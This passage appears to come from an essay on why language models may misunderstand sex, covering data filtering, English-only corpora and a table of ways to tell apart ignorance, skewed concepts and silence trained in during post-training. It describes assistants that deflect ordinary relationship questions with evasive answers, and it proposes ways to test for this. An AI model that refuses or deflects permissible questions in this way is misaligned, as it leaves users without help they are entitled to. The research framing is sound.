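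Models that learn from many languages should do better, but *Olmo 3*, for example, kept only web pages that contained English. English text isn't evenly distributed either. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3 per cent of C4's pages came from computers in the United States, and that India hosted only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States did. (This is a rough guide, because people often host their pages abroad.)

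### Ignorance, distortion and silence

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether something is wrong with a couple in their forties who had sex twice last month, and she gets a useless answer. The assistant may lack the concept of sex, have a skewed one, or have learned in post-training to avoid the subject. One answer can't show which, but several tests together might:

| Cause | The assistant's answer | The same model before post-training | Its errors on many such questions |
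|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | Muddles sex with affection in general | Just as muddled | In no consistent direction |
| Skewed concept | "One of them is probably having an affair" | Much the same | Towards what people like to write about |
| Trained silence | "You could ask a counsellor" | A sensible answer | Few, once it answers |

The most useful comparison is probably between a model before and after safety training. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) gave both versions the same sexual prompts. The original version continued with sexual content, while the trained version wrote about cameras or graphic design in prose of similar quality. This shows that training can make a model avoid sexual content without making it write worse. The result isn't evidence that either version understood sex, since some of the continuations made little sense.

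A model's silence about sex is weak evidence of ignorance for another reason. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found adult content among the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, although the model does not typically write such content.

Many companies don't release the version of a model that existed before post-training. In those cases, testers could ask questions that the assistant has no reason to avoid, such as whether a couple would be more hurt by a forgotten birthday or by a partner who flinches when touched. If the assistant answers these well but refuses more explicit questions, post-training is the likely cause of the refusals.

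To tell a skewed concept from a missing one, testers need to know the truth as well as what people write. They could ask a model to estimate how often couples of different ages have sex and compare its answers with those of large, representative surveys. If its wrong answers were consistently too dramatic, its concept would be skewed. The surveys would be imperfect evidence, because some respondents exaggerate or hide things, and they don't all count the same acts as sex.

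A more expensive test would show whether filtering caused the problem. Researchers could train models from scratch with and without writing about sex, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with certain texts about biology. Filtering and safety training can also affect the same model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content from its training text and later gave it safety training. If such a model avoids talking about sex, undoing the safety training might reveal that it knows little about the subject.

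### What corrects people

People also learn about sex from films, pornography and friends who exaggerate. A twenty-year-old man who has learned mainly from pornography may have a more distorted idea of sex than a language model, which has probably also read sex educators explaining what pornography gets wrong. But he can find out he is mistaken when a partner laughs, says something hurts, or tells him she would rather just talk, or when his own feelings surprise him.

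People can pick up distortions from what others say and write, and keep them when experience can't correct them. *Event knowledge in large language models* points out that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the poor information in sighted people's speech. Similarly, someone who has read many romances but never lived with anyone may expect a husband to guess what she wants.

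A language model can get corrections from surveys, from educators and from users who tell it that it has described marriage wrongly. These are useful, but they come from people who noticed a mistake and were willing to write about it. When a woman moves her husband's hand or turns away from a kiss, he may learn something that neither of them will write down.
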